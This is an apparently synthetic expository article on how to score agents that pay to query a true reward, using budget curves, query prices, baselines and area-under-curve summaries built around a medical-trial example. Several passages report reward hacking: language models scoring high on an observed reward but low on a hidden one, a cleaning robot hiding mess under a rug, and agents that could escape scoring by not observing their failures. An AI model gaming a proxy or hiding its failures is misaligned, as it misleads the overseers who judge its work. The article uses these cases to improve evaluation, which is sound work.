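# Measuring agents by true-reward return at each query budget, and how the price of a query changes their ranking

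## Agents that can ask for the true reward, and why one score is not enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, chooses a series of actions and learns from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each one. The sum of the rewards over a run is the return. Textbook methods assume that the reward always arrives and costs nothing, as it does in a video game with a score on the screen. But when a person has to judge what the agent did, or a laboratory has to run a test, measuring each reward takes time and money. One option is to let the agent decide when the reward is worth measuring. Comparisons between such agents have to account for the time and money spent on measurement as well as the return.

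Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give a medical example. A trial compares two cheap treatments, but having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 rounds, the difference between the treatments is tiny, and the experimenters must decide whether to continue the trial.

The *true reward* is the quantity the designers care about, which in this example is whether the patient got better. An *oracle* is a source that reveals the true reward when asked. Here the doctors are the oracle, though in some studies an expert's guidance stands in for the reward itself. A *query* is one request to the oracle, which here means one evaluation. The *query budget* is the largest number of queries an agent may make in a run. At £5,000 per evaluation, a hospital with £1 million has a budget of 200.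 The *query price* is the cost of one query in units of reward. The reward here counts cured patients, so someone has to decide how many cures £5,000 is worth. If the health service would pay £25,000 for one more cure, the query price is 0.2 cures.

A *proxy* is a signal that the agent can see without a query and that usually, but not always, goes with the true reward. In the trial, it might be how patients say they feel as they leave the clinic. Proxies can be badly misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), four language models played small grid games with two scores: an observed reward and a hidden one that tracked what the designers wanted. In a game called Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. In another, Tomato Watering, the ranking of the four models by observed reward was the exact reverse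 of their ranking by hidden reward. GPT-5-mini had the highest observed score (13.26) and the lowest hidden score (3.41), while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, which was the lowest observed score and the highest hidden score. The other three hidden scores were within 0.4 of each other, so their order means little, but Qwen3-235B-Instruct's lead is clear. None of these models could ask for the hidden reward, but ranking agents by a proxy can also put the wrong one first when they can ask. A sound comparison scores every agent on true reward, including rewards the agent never saw.

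### Where the problem came from

The idea of limiting access to the true reward comes from work on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising an AI system when checking its behaviour properly takes too much time or effort to do often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. The true reward is roughly how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. The user can't do this for every training example, so training relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can do well on that signal by hiding the mess under a rug.

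Their framework for studying this is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of the timesteps or episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task), but the evaluator still scores it on all of them. In one version, the agent sees a random subset of its rewards. In the active version, which they thought the most interesting, the agent requests the rewards that would help it most, and it should use few requests and little training time.

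Amodei and colleagues also proposed a simple experiment in which the agent sees the reward on a random 10% of episodes, to test whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would with the reward on every episode. They expected success on easy control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

Later results are mixed. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on 4,000 mathematics problems with answers and 12,000 without. It did better on every benchmark used than the same model trained on 45,000 problems with answers, but this depended on a new method for deciding which unanswered problems to trust. Simply adding 3,000 unanswered problems to 1,000 answered ones, with the model's own confidence as the reward, raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

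Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, got a less cheerful answer on small simulated tasks. They revealed the reward in a chosen share of a task's states (the situations an agent can be in) and measured the return of the policy that an algorithm then learned. On a task called Graph, the best of five simple rules for choosing states reached a return of 3.8 with 10% of the states labelled, against 8.0 with 90%. Their figures also imply that the best possible choice of states would have reached about 7.0 at that same 10%. So most of the shortfall came from asking about the wrong states, not from asking too seldom. (Finding the ideal choice took a search that used feedback on finished policies, which the simple rules did without.)

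The 10% question probably has no general answer, because the answer depends on the task and on how well an agent picks its queries and uses the replies. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* makes a related point about human overseers. In its central cases, people could understand any one action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes too many actions for that. The overseers have to limit the time they spend on each action, and better techniques improve oversight for the same amount of human time.

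### The objective and its two extremes

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a 2016 workshop, turned the active version into a definite problem. At each step the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to see the reward for it. Seeing the reward costs a fixed amount $c > 0$. In the notation of Schulze and Evans, the agent's total after $T$ steps is

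$$\text{Return}(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(\mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t)-i_t\,c\bigr),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action, and $i_t$ equals 1 if the agent paid to see the reward and 0 if it did not. A clearer name for this total is *net return*: the true-reward return minus the query price times the number of queries used. The number that counts is queries used, not queries allowed. An agent with permission to ask 200 times that asks 40 times pays for 40.

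The reward term has no $i_t$ in front of it, so rewards that the agent never observed still count. A patient who gets worse is a loss to the trial whether or not a doctor wrote it down. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. If unobserved rewards didn't count, an agent could improve its score by not observing its failures.

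Krueger and colleagues write the objective as a loss to be minimised. They start with the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which an agent picks one of several options over and over. Let $\mu^*$ be the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ the indicator for a query. The expected regret over $n$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}_n=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\mu^*-R_t+cQ_t)\right].$$

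This is the expected shortfall relative to a player who always picks the best option and never needs to ask. Since $n\mu^*$ is the same for every agent, ranking agents from lowest to highest regret gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected net return.

What a good agent does depends on how large $c$ is relative to the rewards at stake. At $c=0$ the agent can query every time, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. At a very high $c$ no information is worth the query, so the agent should never ask and should act on its prior beliefs. In between, it has to choose when to ask. For bandits, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that skips a query enters the next round with the same knowledge and one round fewer in which to use it. If a query was not worth $c$ before, it cannot be worth $c$ now. In the medical trial,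 likewise, one more evaluation is eventually not worth another £5,000.

The query price also makes the problem harder. When an agent compares two nearly equal options in an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse one loses only the small gap between them. With a query price, each informative try costs at least $c$, however small the gap. Krueger and colleagues place the paid version in a class of problems where worst-case regret over $n$ rounds grows like $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ for ordinary bandits. Ignoring constants, that means a regret of 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary bandit.

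### Why the usual exploration methods never ask

Reinforcement learning's well-tested methods for trying uncertain actions mostly fail here. Optimistic methods add a bonus to every uncertain reward and then plan as if the inflated figures were correct. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the world at random from the agent's current beliefs and plans as if that version were true. In both cases the agent plans as if it already knew the world, so a query would reveal nothing and still cost $c$, and the plan never includes one. Schulze and Evans point out that simple trial-and-error value learning also fails, because the agent learns a lower value for any action with a query than for the same action without one, and so stops querying.

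*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes an agent near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it gives up some reward to push a button. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins. It takes the left one because it is nearer, observes no reward, and so has no evidence for lowering its estimate. It therefore keeps taking the left coin every time. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button before it can learn this.

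Agents for this setting therefore need a separate rule for when to ask. One rule in Schulze and Evans queries each action in each state the first $N$ times it comes up. Another, from Krueger and colleagues, queries only while the cost of enough queries to change the agent's choice is smaller than a multiple of what it stands to lose by keeping that choice. Both groups compared such rules at fixed query prices. The rules have adjustable parameters, which makes agents harder to compare. The same learner will usually get a different return and make a different number of queries with $N=2$ than with $N=20$.

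### A budget is a limit, a price is a charge

Budgets and prices both discourage asking, but in different ways. Under a fixed budget, the agent may ask up to $B$ times, gains nothing by leaving queries unused, and wins by having the highest return. Chaudhari and colleagues fix the number of states to label and look only at the return. Under a price, the number of queries may be unlimited, but each one subtracts $c$, so an agent that stops early keeps the saving. For example, a hospital has a budget if it receives a grant for 200 evaluations that it can't spend on anything else, but it faces a price if it pays £5,000 for each evaluation out of money that could have treated another patient. A practical advantage of the budget is that nobody has to decide what a cure is worth in pounds.

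### Oracles that give something other than rewards

Some of the evidence on query-using agents comes from related settings, where the oracle supplies an expert's action or the correct answer to a question instead of a reward. These agents can still be measured by true-reward return and number of queries, with a budget or a price. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) even applies this approach to an agent that observes the state of its surroundings at a cost. The paper's "costed return" is again rewards minus observation costs.

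The value of a query depends on whether the oracle reports a reward or supplies an action. In the problem of Krueger and colleagues, the agent chooses its action before deciding whether to see the reward, so the reply can improve only later choices. An expert's action can raise the return at that very step, even if the agent learns nothing from it. Twenty queries to a doctor who reports outcomes are therefore not equivalent to twenty queries to a doctor who chooses the treatment, and a ranking of agents under one kind of oracle is weak evidence about their ranking under the other.

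### Two agents with two numbers each

Suppose two agents, A and B, each assign treatments to the same 100 patients and may ask for an evaluation of any patient they treat. A cures 60 patients and asks for 10 evaluations, while B cures 75 and asks for 40. Which agent is better?

Agent B cures more patients, but agent A makes fewer queries. Cures per query (6 for A, a little under 2 for B) is a poor way to combine the two numbers, because an agent that asked once and cured only 20 patients would beat both. Net return combines them sensibly, but only after somebody has set a price per query.

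| Agent | Patients cured | Queries used | Net return at 0.2 cures per query | Net return at 1 cure per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 58 | 50 |
| B | 75 | 40 | 67 | 35 |

The lower price applies to a health service that would pay £25,000 for a cure, and the higher one to a service that would pay only £5,000. The doctors charge both services the same fee and the agents behave identically in both columns, yet the agents' ranking reverses. If B had cured its 75 patients with 8 queries, A would not have ranked ahead at any price, and one score would have been enough. Here the ranking depends on the price, so any single score assumes one.

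If the hospital can run only 10 evaluations, B cannot achieve its 75 cures, and the table doesn't show how many it would achieve. B could do better than A or much worse. Chaudhari and colleagues' results on Graph show that the ranking can change with the budget. With 10% of the states labelled, a rule that favours the states most common in the data returned 3.8, and a rule that increasingly favours states leading to high estimated value returned 3.2. With 50% labelled, the first returned 7.2 and the second 7.7.

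## Running the agents and recording return at each query budget

To find out how many patients B would cure with only 10 evaluations, an experimenter has to rerun B with that limit. Running every agent at several limits gives each one a *budget curve*, which plots its mean true-reward return against its query budget.

The table below gives such results for A, B and two more invented agents, C and D. Each agent chooses treatments for 100 patients, and its return is the number it cures. To keep the arithmetic simple, every agent uses its whole budget in every run, and the means are exact.

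| Agent | Budget 0 | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 50 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 55 | 80 | 90 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 64 | 66 | 68 |
| D | 25 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 62 |

A cures 40 patients with no evaluations, more than any other agent. Its first 10 evaluations add 20 cures, and the next 90 add only 5. B starts lowest, at 20, but climbs for much longer, gaining 60 cures over its first 50 evaluations and another 10 over the last 50. C rises from 30 to 64 over the first 20 evaluations and gains only 4 more over the next 80. D's curve has much the same shape as C's but is lower at every budget.

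A leads at budgets of 0 and 10, C leads at 20, and B leads at 50 and 100. A hospital that chose B because it cures 75 patients with 40 evaluations, but could then afford only 10, would have cured only 35 patients, fewer than with any of the other three agents.

### The procedure

Measuring such curves takes six steps.

1. Decide what counts as one query, and whether the budget covers one episode or a whole run.
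2. Choose the budgets. Use the same ones for every agent, and include zero.
3. Run every agent at every budget, along with three baselines: an agent that never asks, one that always asks and one that asks at random. Repeat each run with different seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices).
4. Score each run on the true reward, with scores that the agent never sees.
5. Record the queries each agent used next to the queries it was free to use, and count the queries that went into choosing its settings.
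6. Report the mean return at each budget, the number of seeds and an interval.

This is expensive if the oracle is real. With 20 seeds, the four agents need 400 runs and 14,400 evaluations, which would cost £72 million at £5,000 per evaluation. Active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label, has the same problem. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) calls it the validation paradox. To find out which query method works best on a new data set, someone would have to label the examples that each method picks, even though these methods are meant to save labels. Experimenters therefore mostly work in simulators, or with data whose answers they already have, and reveal an answer only when the agent queries it.

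### What counts as one query

A budget of 100 queries means something different in each of three papers, because they count different things. In Schulze and Evans's experiments, a query reveals the reward for one action. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), it reveals the score of one complete episode. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) counts calls to a language model, which suggests the next action to an agent learning to find objects in a simulated grid world.

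The period the budget covers also matters. Shihab and colleagues allow 60 calls per episode but report totals over 60 episodes, so each total can include up to 3,600 calls. A query should count against the budget even if the language model's reply contains no usable action, because the agent has still made the call. Reusing an old reply doesn't count, because it requires no new call.

Even queries of the same kind can take different amounts of time to answer. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviews 164 studies of machine learning for wildlife recordings and camera-trap images. An expert can confirm a clear animal call in seconds, but an ambiguous one may need extensive analysis, and query methods often pick the ambiguous ones. The method that needs the fewest labels may therefore not need the fewest expert hours. Experiments with a simulated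 annotator can't show this difference, because every label takes the computer the same time. When a person answers the queries, the time spent on each answer is worth recording too.

### Choosing the budgets

Comparing an agent's return with its return at a budget of zero shows how much its queries contributed. At a budget of 100, A and D cured similar numbers of patients, 65 and 62. Without queries, A cured 40 and D cured 25, so the queries added 25 cures for A and 37 for D.

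The highest budget should be the most queries anyone might realistically use, and every agent should be run at that budget. *COCO* (Hansen, Tušar and colleagues, 2016), a guide to testing numerical optimisation programs, notes that algorithms are comparable only up to the smallest budget given to any of them. For the budgets in between, it suggests increasing by a roughly constant factor, as in 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 (times the number of variables in the problem). This puts more points at the low end, where curves usually bend.

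Testing too few budgets can hide the best agent. Suppose the hospital had tested only budgets of 0 and 100 evaluations. A straight line between C's two results would predict about 38 cures at 20 evaluations, but C achieves 64. From those two budgets, nobody would guess that C leads at any budget. After a first round of runs, it makes sense to add budgets wherever a curve bends sharply or two curves cross. For example, B overtakes C somewhere between 20 and 50 evaluations. Straight lines put the crossing near 32, but runs at 30 and 40 would give much better evidence of where it is.

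Crossings like this appear in published work. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour instead of by trying things out. Researchers often train several versions, test them in the real environment and keep the best. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) plots the performance of several methods against the number of such tests. The preference between two of them, CRR and BREMEN, reverses once the budget reaches 8 tests. A study that reported only one budget would not have shown that their order depends on the budget.

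### A fresh run for each budget, or one long run

An experimenter can get a curve from one run, instead of one run per budget, by giving the agent a budget of 100 queries and recording its return after 10, 20 and 50. This suits an *anytime algorithm*, which *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) defines as one that returns its best solution so far whenever it is interrupted.

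The shortcut assumes that the agent's first 10 queries would be the same whether its limit was 10 or 100. In *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform*, Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017) tested a search method that breaks this assumption. The method keeps a population of candidate solutions, and they made the population's size depend on the total budget. On a problem with ten variables, the population was 12 for a budget of 100 trials, 27 for 1,000 and 48 for 10,000. The versions with smaller budgets improved faster at the start, so reading the 10,000-trial run at its hundredth trial would have understated what the method can do with a budget of 100.

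An agent that knows its query budget has the same problem. With 10 evaluations for 100 patients, it should save them for the choices that matter most, whereas with 100 it can ask about every patient. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, makes this point in a 2026 note on expenditure-to-score curves, which plot an agent's score against the money, time or text it uses. One long run and several separate runs are comparable only if the agent's behaviour depends only on the past, not on what it expects. METR says that agents should ideally know their budget and how they will be scored, but that it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

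Whether to tell the agents their query budget should depend on how people will use them. A hospital with a grant for 50 evaluations can tell its agent that number, so the test can too. If the hospital's funding could stop at any moment, it doesn't know the budget in advance, and the test should withhold it. In both cases, every agent in the comparison should get the same information.

When the return covers the whole run, as in the medical example, an agent's return at a budget of 10 can't be taken from a run with a budget of 100. At the tenth query the agent has treated only some of its patients, and by the end it has had the help of later queries. To measure the return at a budget of 10, the experimenter has to refuse all queries after the tenth and let the agent treat the remaining patients with what it knows. This is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter can copy the agent after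 the tenth query and continue the copy without an oracle.

Fresh runs are practical if the budgets are well spaced. Tušar and colleagues' formulas give 500,500 trials for separate runs at every budget from 1 to 1,000, but at most 4,859 for ten budgets per factor of ten. In the medical example, fresh runs at all five budgets take 180 evaluations per agent and seed, compared with 100 for a single long run. This modest increase is worthwhile because it removes the need for a doubtful assumption.

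### Settings, and the queries used to choose them

The experimenter has to decide whether to tune an agent's settings once or separately for each budget. If the agent's rule is to ask the first $N$ times, larger budgets suit larger values of $N$. Tuning $N$ at each budget gives a higher return curve, but only someone who knows the budget beforehand and can run a search at each one will get those results.

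A reasonable solution is to treat the tuning rule as part of the agent and fix it before the experiment. Tušar and colleagues' population formula is one such rule. Similarly, in offline reinforcement learning, Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so that researchers can compare methods without quietly changing the range from task to task.

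The agents should also get equal tuning. Schulze and Evans kept the settings of their own planning agent fixed across all tasks, and did the same for the first-$N$ rule. A third agent, based on Krueger and colleagues' rule, did so badly with fixed settings that they tuned it separately for each kind of task. This extra tuning helped the third agent, so their own agent's wins over it are, if anything, understated. But on one of their hardest tasks the third agent returned 39.3 and theirs returned 32.9, and the extra tuning makes that result hard to interpret.

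Tuning also queries the oracle, and these queries are easy to leave out of the count. Jackson and colleagues found that many papers on offline reinforcement learning report results after extensive tuning in the real environment, although the point of the field is to do without such trials. They propose plotting return against the number of tuning trials. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the method's range, then pick 8 of them to simulate tuning. In each trial, a selection program runs one of the 8 policies for one episode and receives only that episode's noisy score. After each trial, they plot the true average return of the policy that looks best so far.

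In the medical example, suppose B's designers tried four settings with 20 evaluations each before they obtained 55 cures at a budget of 20. A hospital that has to repeat this process will use 100 evaluations in all, enough to get 68 cures from C with no tuning. But if a hundred hospitals can share B's settings, the tuning adds less than one evaluation per hospital. The report should therefore give the number of tuning queries separately and name the task they came from. Hansen and colleagues similarly ask for the approximate number of settings tried and the total budget used on them.

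The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of query method. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) tested a large grid of experimental settings and concluded that two different combinations lead to the same findings only by chance. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* argues that a query method's advantage has no practical value if tuning the underlying model's learning rate would erase it. The baselines therefore need as much tuning as the agents.

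### Scoring with rewards the agent never sees

An agent that can see its scores can select solutions that scored well by chance. METR (2026) gave six language models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people have competed in public since 2024. The agents could time their solutions as often as they liked, and training times vary from run to run, so METR re-ran each solution reported as an improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had appeared to make steady progress, but their final solutions were no faster than the starting point. The re-runs confirmed a gain of about 1.5% for the best result, which came from Opus 4.8.

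The timings that the models saw correspond to an agent's queries, and the later re-runs correspond to its score. Without the re-runs, the curves for two models would have risen even though those models had achieved nothing.

Giving an agent credit for its best attempt causes a related problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), let language models submit answers repeatedly and plotted their success against the amount of text they had processed. The unit is the token, a word or part of a word. If $s_i$ is the best score in run $i$ and $\kappa_i$ is the token count at which the model first reached it, the curve for that run is

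$$S_i(t)=s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

which is zero until the best answer arrives and $s_i$ from then on. The published curve is the average over runs. Such a curve can never fall, even if the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In half of the runs the models got no information about whether an answer was right, so they couldn't have known which one to keep. Picking it out would have taken an oracle. When McFadyen and colleagues scored these runs by the first or last answer instead, success rates fell on most of the tests, though their conclusions about the value of extra tokens stayed the same.

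Scoring the agent can also cost money. A simulator provides the true rewards for free, and in a one-off experiment the experimenter pays for them. But an organisation that uses the agent for real work has to check the results, often with the same experts. McEwen and colleagues write the total budget as $B = B_{\text{train}} + B_{\text{val}}$, where the two terms cover training and validation. They found that studies almost never count validation. The agent's own queries are a poor substitute for a separate check. They cover cases that are unusually hard for the agent, so an error rate based on them will be too high.

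Setting aside evaluations to check the results can change which agent is best. If the hospital has 50 evaluations and needs 30 for checking, only 20 are left for the agent. The hospital should then choose C, with 64 cures, although B leads at a budget of 50.

### Return while learning and return afterwards

Schulze and Evans add up the reward over the entire run, including the early steps when the agent knows little, while Chaudhari and colleagues measure the final policy. Mixing these two quantities can reverse a ranking.

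One agent might experiment on its first 50 patients, curing 25 of them, and then cure 45 of the other 50 with the treatments it has found. A second agent might settle at once on a treatment that works for 75% of patients. Over these 100 patients, the first agent cures 70 and the second cures 75. Over the next 100, the first agent's policy should cure 90 and the second's should again cure 75.

Total return over the run is the right measure for a medical trial, because the early patients matter as much as the later ones. For a robot that learns in a simulator before anyone uses it, the right measure is the final policy's return. A comparison can report both, on separate plots. The four-agent table gives the total over the run.

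### Three baselines

Comparing an agent that uses queries with the best available agent built to work without an oracle shows whether the queries are useful. The first agent's own result at a budget of zero is a weaker baseline, because an agent designed around queries may do badly without them. B, for example, cures only 20 patients at a budget of zero, which is easy to beat.

Return can rise or fall as the query budget grows. An agent that always asks often marks the upper limit on return when the oracle reports true rewards, but it can do worse than one that never asks if the oracle gives advice and the agent follows it. This happened in both of Shihab and colleagues' tasks, where the language model's poor suggestions kept overriding a policy that was improving on its own.

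Under a limit of 10, the always-ask agent asks at its first 10 opportunities and then stops. This simple plan can be hard to beat. Before each call, Shihab and colleagues' agent predicts how much the reply would help. On a task called GoToObj, its return was about 0.03 higher than that of an agent that never asks. It made around 80 calls, while an agent with no effective limit made about 3,400. But an agent that made the same number of calls as early as possible did equally well, to within the noise, in every comparison.

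The third baseline queries at random times and should make the same number of queries as the agent under test. Otherwise, a difference in return could come from the number of queries rather than their timing. Shihab and colleagues matched the totals, and their agent beat random timing in only one case, on GoToObj with the smaller of two language models. They conclude that most of the benefit came from making a sensible number of queries rather than choosing the right moments.

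In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) used all three baselines on a simulated robot arm that learns to grasp a cube. Their agent, SPARQ, asks for help only when its progress stalls or reverses.

| Agent | Successful grasps | Share of query budget used | Net return at a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
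| Asks at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always asks | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ matches the always-ask agent with half the queries, but the random agent does the same with slightly fewer queries than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task is simple enough for help to be useful at almost any time. This is plausible, but it means the experiment gives no evidence for SPARQ's way of choosing when to ask. Without the random agent, the result would have looked like a clear success for SPARQ, and McEwen and colleagues report that many studies in their field leave out the random baseline.

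If the agent can make repeated attempts, another useful control is to let it try again without seeing the oracle's reply. McFadyen and colleagues did this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Crediting all 25.2 points to the oracle would have considerably overstated its value.

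### Queries used and queries allowed

The always-ask agent in the robot experiment used only 26.6% of its query budget. The published figures imply a budget of five queries per episode, of which it used 1.33 on average, presumably because the arm usually grasped the cube within a step or two. The budget never constrained any of the agents, so raising it from five to fifty would not have changed their returns. The experiment shows how these agents behave when they can ask freely, but not which would do best with a tighter budget, such as one query for every two episodes.

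Tests of language models also commonly set limits that no run reaches. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 10 million tokens per run on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored with criteria written by doctors. When the models got no feedback, every run ended before the limit because the model had begun to repeat itself. On TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, 34.5% of runs without feedback reached the limit.

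A curve of return against query budget can be flat because more queries don't help or because the agent has stopped making them. In an extreme case from Shihab and colleagues, the most cautious version of their agent, which relied on a mathematically guaranteed error margin, never judged a query worth making. Its results were identical to those of an agent that never queries, on a task where querying helped other agents. Only the number of queries used shows which explanation applies. Net return also depends on this number, and if an agent adapts its querying to the price, an experimenter has to run it again at each price.

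### Seeds and intervals

Learning agents vary a lot from run to run, and the differences between good query rules are often small. Shihab and colleagues ran each agent with the same 20 seeds and compared agents seed by seed, so that luck affecting both agents largely cancels out. For GoToObj with the smaller language model, the gain over never asking was 0.029, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.045. Without pairing, 20 runs of each agent might not have been enough to detect it. The researchers also made 20 comparisons of query timing, enough for about one to look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter test to all 20. The only win over random timing was still significant under that test.

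Muraleedharan and Anamika leave a study with multiple seeds to future work, so the gap between SPARQ (192.4) and random asking (196.6) is too uncertain to rank the two.

An interval reflects only the variation in what was repeated, so it helps to state whether that was the training, the scoring or the choice of tasks. Jackson and colleagues repeated their simulated tuning 500 times for each method, but drew from the same 20 trained policies each time. More repetitions would narrow the intervals without showing how much the results would change with 20 new policies. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on every task, but they used only 12 tasks from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, so a few unusual problems could move the average.

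### When one budget is enough

If every agent's curve is flat over the range of interest, measuring return at one budget is enough. METR's note on expenditure-to-score curves makes the same point about AI agents in general. It says the plain score is fine where it hardly changes with spending, provided the spending was reasonable.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, at the token limits usual in published tests and at much larger ones. On HealthBench, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average, with large differences between models. Token budgets raise the same measurement problem as oracle-query budgets. Under this set-up, one score per model is adequate for HealthBench but not for FrontierMath.

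AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the score at the end of a rising curve as a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For one recent model, this estimate was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher at the larger limit.

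METR's experiment on training speed adds human workers to the plot. METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed, which gave horizons of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. With an estimate of $1,000, the horizons were $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, which reversed their order. The agents' curves were the same in both calculations, so publishing the curves lets readers substitute their own estimate of the cost of human work.

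McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has levelled off by its gain over the last doubling of the budget. They divide this gain by $\log_{10} 2$ to convert it to a gain per tenfold increase, and call the remaining growth weak if the result is below 1 percentage point. By this rule, none of the four medical agents has levelled off at 100 evaluations. A gained 1 cure from the last doubling, or 3.3 per tenfold increase. The gain per tenfold increase is 6.6 for C and D, and 33 for B. The threshold is a convention, and a hospital might well treat A's curve as flat, but it would still need more than one budget to compare A with B.

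Showing that an agent's return curve is flat requires testing the agent at two or more query budgets. A single score is enough only if someone has already tested similar agents on the same task at several budgets and checked that they used the extra queries.

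## Reducing a budget curve to one area

A study of ten agents on twelve tasks at five budgets produces 600 mean returns. Most readers want fewer numbers, and active learning researchers have a standard way of providing them. In active learning, queries are requests for labels, and the trained model's accuracy takes the place of return. *ALdataset* (Zhan and Chan, 2020) proposed summarising each curve by the area under it, a single number that uses every budget tested. The paper called this the area under the budget curve, and pointed out that a score at one fixed budget can't settle which method is better, because some methods do well with few labels and then level off, while others pull ahead only later.

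The drawback is that the ranking can depend on how the area is calculated. Among the four medical agents, the same set of returns can put either A or B first.

### Calculating the area

Let $b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_n$ be the tested budgets and $G_i$ the mean return at budget $b_i$. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them. Dividing by the width of the range turns the area into the average height of the curve:

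$$\bar G=\frac{1}{b_n-b_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{G_{i-1}+G_i}{2}\,(b_i-b_{i-1}).$$

Agent A cures 40, 60, 62, 64 and 65 patients at budgets of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Its area is

$$\frac{50\times 10+61\times 10+63\times 30+64.5\times 50}{100}=\frac{6225}{100}=62.25.$$

So A cures 62.25 patients on average over this range. The same calculation gives 70.0 for B, 62.20 for C and 55.75 for D.

*nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025), a large test of active learning on three-dimensional medical scans, normalises in a similar way, so a method that scores 0.8 at every budget gets an area of 0.8. Some studies don't divide by the width of the budget range, so their areas grow with it. Mittal, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Best Practices in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation*, trained models to outline objects in a well-known collection of photographs. Choosing images at random had an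 area of 13.92 in an experiment that ran from 5% to 25% of the images labelled, and 28.85 in one that ran from 10% to 50%. Dividing by the widths of those ranges gives similar average scores, 69.6 and 72.1 out of 100.

Another variant measures improvement by subtracting the area under a flat line at the starting score. *BALD-SAM* (2026) uses it to study where to place the next point on an image so that a program can outline an object. The subtraction doesn't affect the ranking if all the methods start at the same score, but the medical agents start at different ones. Subtracting each agent's return at a budget of zero removes A's credit for the 40 patients it cures without any help, leaving 22.25 for A and 30.75 for D. D would then rank above A even though A cures more patients at every budget in the table.

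### The weights in an area

The area is a weighted average of the measured returns. Each budget's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours, divided by the width of the range, and the budgets at the ends count only the gap on one side. For the medical agents this gives

$$\bar G=0.05\,G_0+0.10\,G_{10}+0.20\,G_{20}+0.40\,G_{50}+0.25\,G_{100},$$

where the subscripts are now the budgets themselves.

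The return at 50 evaluations therefore counts eight times as much as the return at zero. This weight comes from the wide gaps between 50 and the budgets on either side, not from a judgment that a hospital is eight times as likely to have money for 50 evaluations as for none.

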